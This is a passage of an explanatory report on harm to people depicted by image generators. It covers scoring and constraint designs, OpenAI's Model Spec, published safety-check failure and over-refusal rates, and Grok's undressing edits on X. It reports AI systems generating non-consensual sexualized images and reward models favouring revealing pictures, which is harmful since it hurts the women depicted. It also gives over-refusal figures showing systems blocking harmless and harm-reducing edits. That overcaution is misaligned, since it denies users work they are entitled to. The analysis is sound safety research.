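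| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

### Subtracting harm from the reward

The simplest design is a weighted sum:

score = *R* − λ*H*

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward it takes to make up for one unit of harm. A and B tie when 0.9 − 0.8λ = 0.6 − 0.1λ, which gives λ = 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. The system picks A if λ is below that value and B if λ is between it and 6. Above 6, even B's small harm outweighs its reward, and the system refuses.

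Developers of image generators already add up scores in this way. *DeRaDiff* (2026) writes out the formula for a trained generator's output with such a sum in place of a single score. The probability of each image is then proportional to

(original probability) × exp(Σ λᵢ*r*ᵢ ÷ β)

where each *r*ᵢ is one score, λᵢ is its weight and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. Harm enters as a score with a negative weight. This training makes A rarer but never rules it out. If the original model made A and B equally often, then with a harm weight of 1 and β = 0.2 the new one still makes A about 12% of the time.

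In a weighted sum, enough enjoyment can also outweigh any harm. At λ = 1, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.5, so the system chooses B, in which the colleague keeps her jacket. Suppose training produces a version of A with a reward of 1.6, while B stays the same. A then scores 0.8 and wins, although it is no less harmful than before. This could easily happen, because many reward models have no maximum score and some give higher scores to revealing pictures of women.

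The developer could cap rewards at 1, so that A never scores more than 0.2 at λ = 1. Multiplying the reward by a safety score, as OpenAI does in safe completion, also helps. If safety is 1 − *H*, A gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Even with the maximum reward of 1, A would get only 0.2.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) builds safety into the reward without training a separate model to judge harm. It uses CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and treats safety as a direction in the space those numbers define. The paper reports better results on standard safety tests than training on fixed examples, with no loss of quality on harmless requests.

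### Keeping harm under a cap

With a constraint, the system looks for the highest reward among responses whose harm stays under a cap *d*:

maximize *R*, subject to *H* ≤ *d*

If *d* is 0.2, the cap excludes A, and B beats a refusal by 0.6 to 0. Raising A's reward to 1.6 changes nothing.

The cap fails if the harm classifier wrongly gives A a score of, say, 0.15, because A then counts as acceptable and wins on reward. This can happen even if the classifier is rarely wrong. If the system makes a hundred swimsuit pictures and the classifier misjudges one, the coworker gets that one, because it has a higher reward than every picture of the colleague in her jacket.

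A cap also needs a harm score with a fixed zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula can't supply one, since it only uses the difference between two scores, and a picture can be less harmful than another and still be unacceptable. *Safe RLHF* (2023) solved this for a language model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training.) Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also marked each answer as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of comparisons and a separate "cost model" on the second, using this loss:

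−log σ(*C*(*w*) − *C*(*l*)) − log σ(*s*(*w*)*C*(*w*)) − log σ(*s*(*l*)*C*(*l*))

*C* is the cost, *w* is the more harmful answer of the pair and *l* the less harmful one. *s* is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term ranks the two answers, as in ordinary preference training. The other two make zero the border between harmful and harmless answers by pushing the costs of harmful ones above it and the costs of harmless ones below it.

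The crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when asked about the two qualities separately (69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when asked for one overall preference (62%). Still, a cost model trained on data from all rounds misclassified the safety of about one in seven test answers.

### A weight that adjusts itself

A developer can't check every picture that a generator might ever make. *Safe RLHF* started from a cap on each answer and then replaced it with a cap on the average, which is easier to train for. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the training program adjusts as it goes. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, the model learns to raise

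average of [*R* − λ(*H* − *d*)]

while the program keeps changing λ. A simple rule for doing so is

new λ = old λ + step size × (average *H* − *d*)

with λ never allowed below zero. If there is too much harm, the weight on harm rises, and if there is less than the cap allows, the weight falls.

In the swimsuit example, let the cap *d* be 0.2, the step size 0.5 and the starting λ zero. The generator first makes A, whose harm is 0.6 over the cap, so λ rises by 0.3. A still scores higher than B at 0.3, so the generator makes A again and λ rises to 0.6. B now scores higher. Its harm is 0.1 under the cap, so λ falls by 0.05 each time the generator makes B. Once λ drops below 0.43, the generator makes A again and λ rises by 0.3. From then on, the generator makes A once for every six Bs. The average harm is (0.8 + 6 × 0.1) ÷ 7 = 0.2, which equals the cap.

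Real training changes a model gradually, so it would tend to settle on a mixture rather than switch back and forth. But the mixture is the best solution to the problem as stated, and it puts the colleague in a swimsuit in one picture out of seven. The harm may also be averaged over all users' requests. If a quarter of those were swimsuit edits and the rest did no harm, the generator could make A for every swimsuit edit, because the average harm would be 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is within the limit. Harmless requests, such as birthday cards, would lower the average without helping the colleague.

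In *Safe RLHF*, the language model's share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5% after three rounds of training with this method. New prompts that people wrote between rounds to expose weaknesses probably contributed to the drop. The researchers also compared the first round, which used the adjustable weight, with training at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest fixed weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable weight. GPT-4, another language model, judged that comparison.

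*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* can't guarantee that the finished model meets its cap. Later methods, summarized in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), add statistical guarantees or limit the whole spread of costs, not just the average. Limiting the spread would help the colleague more, because the rare picture with a high cost is the one that hurts her.

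Researchers have begun to use multipliers in diffusion models too. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) adjusts them while the generator removes noise from a picture. This method also enforces limits on average, and the paper contrasts it with guidance techniques, which apply a limit to each image. Guidance techniques are the better fit for a limit that protects depicted people.

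### Ruling pictures out before scoring

A veto removes some pictures from consideration altogether:

choose the highest *R* among pictures with *V* = 0

*V* is 1 if a picture breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The rule might be that an edit can't show a real person in less clothing than the uploaded photo does. Image A breaks this rule, so its reward never counts.

A cap on each image has much the same effect as a veto. The main difference is that a cap depends on a graded score and a cutoff that someone has to pick, while a veto depends on a yes-or-no question that people can write down and argue about. The colleague could understand a rule about clothing and complain when a picture breaks it, but she could do little with a score of 0.19. A system can also apply a veto to the request, before it makes any picture.

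A veto still depends on detecting violations. If the system misclassifies the staff-lunch photo as a drawing, the rule doesn't apply and the coworker gets the picture he asked for. The rule is also crude, because it treats rolled-up sleeves the same as a bikini and stops the colleague from editing a swimsuit onto her own photo.

### Who decides how harmful a picture is?

All three designs take the harm score, or the rule, as given. The results in the example depended almost entirely on A's harm score of 0.8, which was made up. In a real system, the score might come from paid raters, the provider, the law, or people like those depicted.

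Raters are cheap and numerous, but the scores they give depend on who they are. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety ratings of generated images from people of varied backgrounds and compared them with ratings from people applying a written policy. Black raters agreed more with the policy raters about bias, and there was more disagreement among Latinx raters about explicit content. The researchers had no demographic information on the policy raters, so they couldn't tell whether such differences came from expertise or background.

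Averaging can hide the ratings of the people who matter most. Suppose nine of ten raters give a picture a harm score of 0.1, and the tenth, who has been the target of a fake sexual image, gives it 0.9. The average is 0.18, so the picture passes under a cap of 0.2. A majority vote would pass it too.

A provider can apply one policy consistently, and people know whom to blame for it, but the provider earns its money from requesters. OpenAI has asked outsiders to comment on its rules for model behavior. About 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules in pilot studies, though OpenAI said the studies were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". A later round of public input led to several changes in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

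The law has more authority than either, but it mostly determines whether something is allowed, not how bad it is, so it is much better suited to vetoes than to weights. It also varies by country, and the American definition of an intimate image would exclude the swimsuit picture.

People like those depicted know most about how such a picture affects someone. No published work appears to have trained an image generator on the judgments of the people it depicts or the artists it imitates. The closest study, *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), concerns city streets. It drew on two years of work with 30 community organizations in Montreal, including disability groups, youth groups and neighborhood councils. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space welcoming and reduced them to six criteria, such as safety, accessibility and comfort. Eighteen of them then compared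 pairs of generated street scenes, moving a slider toward the better image on three criteria at a time.

The researchers used 35,510 of these judgments to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL with Diffusion-DPO. In about 2,200 further comparisons, participants preferred the new model about 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times, or half the time. Asking people who live with the result therefore had some effect, but a limited one.

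Part of the problem may be that DPO needs a single winner for each pair, so Mushkani and colleagues merged the criteria by majority vote. If one street is safer and the other has better wheelchair access, the training data records only which street won. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which builds on this project, suggests treating neutral answers as a reason to discuss further or to limit how people use the model.

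The same approach could work for likeness. A developer could ask people who have been targeted by sexual fakes to compare edits of volunteers' photos, and ask illustrators to compare imitations of consenting artists. The developer should keep the harm scores from these two groups separate from the requesters' rewards, as *Safe RLHF* did with its two sets of comparisons.

*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of the field, names training for several groups' values as a direction for future work. In 2026, Lamba and colleagues still listed balancing several goals as an open problem.

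### Limits that follow the user's profile

One line of research instead lets the limits vary with the user. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a uniform filter is too strict for some people and too loose for others. A medical teacher may need accurate anatomical images that a parent would want to keep from a child.

They simulated 1,000 users, giving each an age, gender, religion, and state of mental and physical health. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, guessed which kinds of content each user would want to ban or allow. For each sensitive idea, another model wrote a harmful prompt and a safe version of it, and a generator made a picture from each. The preferred picture for a harmful prompt then depended on the user:

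- if the user bans this kind of content, the safe picture wins
- if the user allows it, the harmful picture wins

The researchers trained on these pairs with a version of Diffusion-DPO that also receives the user's profile. They left the original generator unchanged and added a small component that turns the profile into a signal for the part of the model that draws:

combined signal = signal from the prompt + signal from the profile

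For the researchers' own test prompts, automated classifiers flagged 58% of the original Stable Diffusion XL's images as inappropriate. The figure was 39% with the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% with the strictest. With SafetyDPO, which applies the same limits to everyone, it was 46.5%.

GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether each picture respected the limits of the user it was made for. The method's pictures passed 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the best alternative, in which a language model rewrote the prompts. For users not seen in training, the rate was 65%. The method therefore follows a profile better than the alternatives do, but about a third of its pictures still failed, and the users were simulated people whose wishes had been guessed.

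An experiment with an older generator suggests that a user's background reveals little about what they want to see. A model given only the background passed 38% of the time, compared with 51% when given only the lists of banned and allowed content and 64% when given both. Lei and colleagues recommend letting real users set their own limits instead of inferring them.

This approach makes sense for content that affects only the person looking at it. If a horror fan asks for a bloody picture of an invented monster and finds it too much, he is the only one upset by it, and he can change the setting.

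This approach fails for a depicted person because the profile belongs to the user. Lei and colleagues treat sexuality and harassment as matters of personal tolerance. If a man's profile allows sexual content, training marks a sexual picture of his coworker as the better one, regardless of her wishes. Her religion might be a strong reason not to show her in a swimsuit, but the system takes only his religion into account. It could even count the picture as a success because the picture respects every limit he set.

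The researchers exclude illegal content, political content and intellectual property infringement from personalization. A ban on illegal content might stop a fake nude where the law forbids making one, but probably not the swimsuit edit. They also call for a "Universal Safety Floor" for objectively harmful content, such as sexual images of children. Adding non-consensual sexual images of adults to that floor would fix the worst of the problem. For other pictures of real people, the system would need settings from the person depicted, much as Sora let the owners of characters decide who could use them.

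### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The rules below come from the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't list.

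The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from developers who build products on the model come next, followed by users' instructions and then guidelines, which a user can override by implying a different wish. The model should follow the user's instructions within these limits. The document lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as a goal, but it has no general rule for pictures of real people.

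The rules that might protect a third party resemble different designs. The comparison concerns how the rules work on paper, since OpenAI doesn't say which formulas it trains with:

| Rule | Who can override it | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual content involving minors | Nobody | Veto |
| Respect creators and their rights while trying to help | Nobody | Constraint |
| Don't reveal private information about people | Nobody | Constraint, with a cap that depends on context |
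| No erotica, except in contexts such as art, news or science | OpenAI | Veto with exceptions |
| No gratuitous abuse of individuals | Developers and users | Weighted sum, with a weight the user can lower |

The document describes only the first rule as a prohibition without exceptions. Under the rule on creators, the model should be as helpful as it can within a limit. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a protected song, and the model declines but offers to discuss the song's themes. The examples concern lyrics and paywalled articles, so they don't show whether the model may draw in an illustrator's style.

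The rule on abuse is the weakest protection for third parties, because a user may ask for insults as long as they break no other rule. The Model Spec gives the example of a professor who asks the model to mock his own baldness. It makes sense to leave the choice to him because he is the target, but that reason doesn't apply when a user wants a cruel cartoon of someone else.

The Model Spec is less firm on sexual deepfakes than OpenAI's other policies are. Its "hard line" against them appears in a commentary on OpenAI's plans for adult content, and under the document's own terms, commentary doesn't directly instruct the model. The rule itself bars erotica and depictions of non-consensual sexual acts. A swimsuit picture is neither, so protection against one has to come from OpenAI's separate usage policies and the checks around the generator.

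Another rule lets the model transform sensitive material that a user supplies, for example by translating it. Under this rule, the model should "assume that the user has the rights and permissions" to provide the material. The rule doesn't permit the swimsuit edit, because the model may not add new disallowed content. But the assumption suits a document better than a photo of a colleague. The coworker may have the right to share a picture he took at the staff lunch even if the woman in it didn't agree to the edit.

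OpenAI also promises that personalization in ChatGPT will never override any rule that ranks above a guideline. Under that promise, a profile like those in the study by Lei and colleagues could change the tone of an answer but not override the rule on erotica.

### Do vetoes suppress legitimate speech?

Defenders of a weighted sum can object that a veto blocks an image regardless of its value. A ban on nudes of real people would block even a picture of the naked Trump statues, however important the political point. With a weighted sum, a strong enough reason could prevail. A veto also replaces the user's judgment with the developer's. *Position* (2025), a paper about artistic expression in image generators, objects similarly to training on average taste. It argues that overriding a user's instructions in favor of a general preference may undermine the user's autonomy, and that this preference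 belongs to an imaginary average person.

That complaint is strong when only taste is at stake. Someone who asks for an ugly painting should get one, since it leaves nobody else worse off. The complaint is weaker when a developer overrides the user to protect the person in the picture.

The objection also depends on the weighted sum giving political speech extra credit, but *R* measures how much people are expected to like a picture, not how much it contributes to public debate. A crude caricature of a president might score 0.3 while an attractive fake nude of an actress scores 0.9. Lowering λ enough to let the caricature through would let the nude through too. A developer who wants to protect satire would do better to write an exception for it into the rule.

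A narrow veto also leaves the speaker other ways to make the point, such as a clothed caricature or an essay, while a woman shown in a realistic sexual fake has no comparable way to undo the harm. This reply doesn't justify a veto on every picture of a real person, because that broader veto would leave someone who can't draw with no way to make a recognizable cartoon of a senator.

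## How well do checks on requests and finished images work?

A rule against undressing real people protects the colleague only if some part of the system detects that a request breaks it. Companies that run generators on their own servers usually check each request more than once. OpenAI has published more figures than Google on how often such checks fail, but its 2026 reports omit some of the most useful figures.

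### One photo edit, step by step

Suppose the coworker uploads the staff-lunch photo to ChatGPT and asks it to replace the jacket with a swimsuit. In the system OpenAI described in March 2025, the chat model reads the request first and can decline to call the image tool. If it calls the tool, classifiers check the text and the photo and can block the request. If they don't block it, the generator makes the image. A monitor, a model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies to images, then checks the result and can withhold it. In the 2026 versions, the monitor also checks the text and the photo before generation.

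Checks that run before the image is finished have to predict what the generator will draw. A check on the finished image can catch problems that nobody requested, such as a lower neckline that appears because the reward model gave higher scores to revealing pictures.

Several of these checks depend on recognizing that a photo shows a real person. OpenAI tested its classifier on almost 4,000 images. It recognized 99% of the photorealistic people, and about 90% of the images it flagged did show one. But it labeled only 78% of the adults "photorealistic adult". Since it missed so few people, it must have labeled most of the other adults as children. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children, and at launch nobody could edit photos of children. This mistake mostly hurts young-looking adults who want to edit their own pictures.

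### What stricter refusals cost

In the same 2025 report, OpenAI measured the effect of adding the chat model's refusals to the later checks. "Safe" is the share of cases in which the system produced no forbidden image. "Not over-refused" is the share in which it didn't refuse a request that the policy allows. Red-teamers are testers who try to make a system misbehave.

| Test prompts | Safe, later checks only | Safe, with chat refusals | Not over-refused, later checks only | Not over-refused, with chat refusals |
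|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red-teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Machine-written | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

At the red-teamers' rates, if users made 1,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 allowed ones, the chat refusals would stop 16 more forbidden pictures and wrongly turn away 85 more people, or about five people for each picture stopped. That seems justified if the picture is a sexual fake of the colleague, since five people lose a picture and she avoids harm she might never be able to undo. It isn't justified if the picture is a gory monster that would have upset nobody.

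On realistic prompts, the refusals stopped three more forbidden pictures per thousand and wrongly turned away three more people. But those prompts contained only text, so the results don't show how well refusals work when someone uploads a photo.

The red-teamers' results also differ by subject. For erotic content, the refusals raised safety only from 97.1% to 97.9%, because the later checks already caught nearly everything. For violent, abusive or hateful images, they raised safety from 91.4% to 95.2%, but also raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. Unlike nudity, bullying often isn't visible in the finished picture. OpenAI acknowledges that some harassment would be apparent only to the person it targets. For example, if the colleague's kitchen burned down last month, a cheerful picture of her beside a flaming stove could be a cruel joke that no classifier would recognize.

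### The 2026 figures

OpenAI tested the checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, by writing prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counting how many of the resulting images the checks would have caught. An automated grader decided which images broke the policy by taking the consensus of ten judgments. Thinking mode is the one OpenAI trained to answer harmful requests with safe versions.

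| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The model made far fewer forbidden images in thinking mode, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, 87.5% compared with 96.1% in the other mode. The training probably removed the obvious cases and left the subtle ones. As a result, forbidden images would have reached the user at almost the same rate in both modes. The main gain was that requesters more often got a harmless picture instead of a block.

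The two checks complement each other well. A second check helps much less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden images, and the prompt check missed 23% of all the forbidden ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 20 images would have gotten past both checks, and 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. However, the grader is also automated, and these figures don't include any harm it overlooked.

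In September 2026 OpenAI compared version 2.0 with the two models behind version 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare. The share of sexual prompts that led to an unsafe image being shown fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst and to 1.04% with Flare. Neither decrease was statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sexual prompts, but all the percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, in which the number of unsafe images shown fell from four to one with Sunburst.

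OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts whose outcome changed. In the most favorable case, three prompts changed and all three improved. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so the improvement could easily be luck.

With Sunburst, the checks blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts. Only 10.4% led to a safe picture, compared with 90.4% of political prompts.

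### What the 2026 reports leave out

Neither 2026 report gives an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. A system that blocked every request would get a perfect safety score, so a reader can't tell whether version 2.5 got better at recognizing harmful requests or just refused more requests.

It is also hard to tell from these figures how well the checks protect someone like the colleague. The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. With Sunburst, 1.64% of prompts in that category led to an unsafe image. The combined figure doesn't show how often the checks blocked compromising fakes, which protects someone, or religious satire, which may suppress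 legitimate speech.

In 2025, OpenAI reported more about the checks on its Sora 2 video generator. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the checks scored 98.4% for blocking unsafe videos and 97.6% for letting harmless ones through. For sexual content without a likeness, the scores were 96.0% and 96.2%. Similar figures for images would give a depicted person much of the information they might want.

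### From test prompts to people harmed

A failure rate of 0.52% doesn't mean that one ChatGPT user in 200 gets a sexual fake. OpenAI chose prompts that were meant to cause trouble and warns that the rates don't show how often such prompts occur in ordinary use. A rough estimate of the number of harmful pictures would be

requests × share that seek such a picture × failure rate

Suppose users make 100 million photo edits a week, and one in 100,000 is an attempt to make a sexual picture of a real person. At a failure rate of 0.52%, about five of those 1,000 attempts would succeed. If one in 1,000 edits were such an attempt, 520 would succeed. OpenAI doesn't give the actual share in either report, and real attempts may be easier or harder to catch than the test prompts.

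The number of pictures can differ from the number of people harmed, because one man may make 30 pictures of the same woman, and one picture may show three women. Pictures also vary in reach, from a single laptop to a whole office. When a man keeps targeting one woman, the checks have many chances to fail, so the risk to her is higher than the failure rate for a single prompt suggests.

### What Google publishes

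Google publishes detailed scores for picture quality but almost nothing about how often its safeguards fail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) scores ten models or model versions on 13 kinds of task, with margins of error. One task is editing characters, where a better score probably means that a colleague is more recognizable in the image, whether it is a birthday card or a picture of her in a swimsuit. For safety, the document lists the kinds of tests Google ran and the kinds of content it tries to prevent, but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) follow the same pattern.

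Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* goes slightly further, reporting that Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3 in safety tests during development. The tests covered "over-sexualization" as well as explicit content, so Google has at least looked for something like the unrequested undressing that preference training can cause. But the comparison is little help without numbers, since both models could have done badly.

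Users' complaints are some evidence of over-refusal. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who make fashion and swimwear advertisements say their requests are constantly blocked, including one for a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. In *API Issue*, a developer complains that OpenAI's API rejects pictures that ChatGPT will make. People whose requests go through have little reason to post, so these threads don't show how common the problem is.

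### Outside tests of over-refusal

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured over-refusal with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in Minecraft. A language model wrote the prompts, mostly by adapting questions from a similar test for chatbots, and then filtered out the harmful ones. People who checked samples of the remaining prompts agreed that over 92% in every category were harmless. Cheng and colleagues also had the model rewrite a sample of the prompts to be truly harmful.

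Two of the nine categories matter most to depicted people. The table shows the share of prompts that each system refused:

| System | Privacy, harmless | Privacy, harmful | Sexual, harmless | Sexual, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 36.0% | 58.5% | 68.0% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3 (programming interface) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | 88.0% | 93.0% | 36.5% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 14.5% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
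| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 16.5% |

DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused nearly all privacy prompts, meaning those about sensitive information on individuals, whether or not they were harmful. FLUX refused slightly more harmless privacy prompts than harmful ones. Four of the five systems refused almost every harmful sexual prompt, but they also refused at least a third of the harmless sexual prompts.

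Across the systems and categories, the ones that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both measures put them in the same order. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their results show that one system can do better than another on both measures. On average, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts through the programming interface than Imagen 3 did (18.5% compared with 29.1%) and responded safely to more harmful ones (67.4% compared with 57.5%).

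These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused. The systems are also old now.

A provider can reduce over-refusal by rewriting a request before it reaches the generator. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote harmless sexual prompts, FLUX's refusals fell from 62% to 42%. But only 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so a requester could easily get a picture of something else without knowing why.

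### Checking the photo as well as the words

OVERT contains no uploaded photos. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested photo editing with 330 safe and 330 unsafe images, half of them AI-generated. They paired every image with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as improving the image quality. Three would reduce harm, for example by blurring identifying details, and three would make the image more harmful.

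| Share of edits blocked | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harm-reducing instruction, unsafe image | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral instruction, safe image | 10.6% | 6.8% |

Both systems responded mainly to the wording of the instruction. When it was harmful, they blocked edits to safe and unsafe images almost equally often. Sexual images were an exception, probably because developers have long worked on detecting nudity. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in the sexual category and only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones.

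The systems also blocked about a fifth of the edits that would have made an unsafe picture less harmful. If a woman wants to blur her face in a fake picture of herself before showing it to her employer, this kind of refusal fails her both as the user and as the person depicted.

Yang and colleagues also ran the test on 200 ordinary photos. GPT wrongly blocked only 0.7% of harmless edits to these, but it also blocked fewer of the harmful ones (68.5%). That lower rate isn't reassuring for the colleague, because the staff-lunch photo is ordinary too.

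None of the nine instructions is like the swimsuit request, where the photo and the words are a problem only in combination. The test also used older, smaller models and recorded whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. A test of OpenAI's combined check on photos and prompts would need pairs like the coworker's photo and the swimsuit request.

Checks around a model can block harmful requests that the model alone does not. Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor blocked 7.2% of the harmful instructions, but the open-weight model behind it blocked none when Yang and colleagues ran it on their own computers.

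### What a ticked box reveals

Even perfect checks couldn't detect consent, so a provider may ask the requester to attest to it, as Sora did. How much the provider learns from this depends on how many people without consent would tick the box anyway:

odds of consent after ticking = odds before × (share who tick it with consent ÷ share who tick it without)

Suppose nine in ten people who upload a friend's photo for a birthday video have asked the friend, so the odds that an uploader has consent are 9 to 1. If everyone with consent ticks the box and half of the others stop, the odds among those who continue rise to 18 to 1, so the box works fairly well as a reminder in this case.

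For the swimsuit edit, suppose the odds that the user has consent start at 1 to 24, and that everyone with consent ticks the box, as do nine in ten of those without it. The odds then become about 1 to 22, so the provider learns almost nothing from the box, and it learns least in the cases where the harm is greatest.

OpenAI seems to have recognized this weakness. According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), uploaded photos of people came with stricter limits than the characters people set up for themselves. The owner of a character could also see every video that used it, including other people's unpublished drafts, whereas an attestation does not notify the person depicted.

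The *Content Policy* of Luma AI, which makes image and video generators, prohibits sexualized depictions of real people without their "explicit, freely given, and documented consent", so a ticked box is not enough. A signed release would be better evidence, and the swimwear advertisers could supply one, since professional models routinely sign them. The provider would still have to confirm that the person in the photo had signed it.

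### What a watermark does for the person shown

When a harmful picture gets past the checks, the colleague may need to prove that it is fake. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, to its images. A picture can lose this record when a website saves a new copy, so a hidden watermark in the image itself is a useful backup. OpenAI says that version 2.0 added one and that version 2.5 uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

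A detected watermark could save the job of a nurse falsely shown asleep on duty. Like a label, it would help the colleague much less with a swimsuit picture, and it wouldn't help her at all with a picture she never finds.

She also needs a way to check for the watermark. For version 2.0, OpenAI describes an internal tool for assessing whether an image came from its products, so she would have to ask the company to check. If the tool finds nothing, she still can't conclude that the picture is real, because another generator may have made it.

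A watermark that identifies the generator doesn't identify the coworker either. Many Sora videos carried a visible, moving watermark with the creator's name, and OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. A name gives the depicted person someone to report and may make a requester hesitate before sharing. But the account name may not be real, so she might still need the provider's records to find out who made the picture.

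## What happened on platforms that gave requesters more freedom?

OpenAI and Google refuse many photo edits, but other companies have given requesters far more freedom. In late 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let people on its social network X edit almost any photo they found there. For more than two years, the website Civitai hosted models that its users had trained to draw particular real people. Both companies introduced limits after outsiders pressured them.

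### A photo editor in the replies

xAI had built its chatbot, Grok, into X. Anyone could tag Grok in a public conversation, and its answer appeared in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI added photo editing. A user could now reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture for everyone to see.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* compares this with how people made sexual fakes before. They had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photo of the person, generate the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, the photo and the tool were already in the same place, and generating the picture also published it. A requester who might have hesitated to share a fake no longer had to decide that separately.

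If the colleague had posted her staff-lunch photo on X, the coworker could have asked Grok for the swimsuit edit there, and her followers might have seen it before she did. She would have had no reliable way to opt out. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Mikomi, a costume performer who posted a notice that she did not consent to edits. She said that "blocking Grok does not work" and that "nothing works."

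The public replies did make the abuse visible. The women in the Minnesota man's private files found out about the files by luck, whereas a woman on X could often see the request, the account it came from and the picture. Researchers could also count the pictures, which is why we know much more about Grok on X than about private use of any image generator.

### The surge and the first limits

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, up about fourteenfold from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

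Musk's posts probably brought in many of these requesters, but some of the growth might have happened without him, because the feature was new and people were already talking about it.

One person affected was a 23-year-old pre-med student whom Bloomberg calls Maddie. She had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the strangers, X replied that it broke no rules.

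An earlier experiment suggests that her experience wasn't unusual. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, researchers in 2024 reported intimate images to X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations but removed none of the others within three weeks.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by January 3, Grok's account had posted that xAI was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The limit made requesters easier to identify and charged them for the tool, but they could still edit other people's photos in the same ways.

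On January 14, X announced that it had blocked all users, including paying ones, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. The rule was weaker for images of real people that Grok generated from scratch. DW quotes X as saying that it would block such images of people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The protection therefore depended on the requester's location, which the depicted person usually can't know.

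### How many images?

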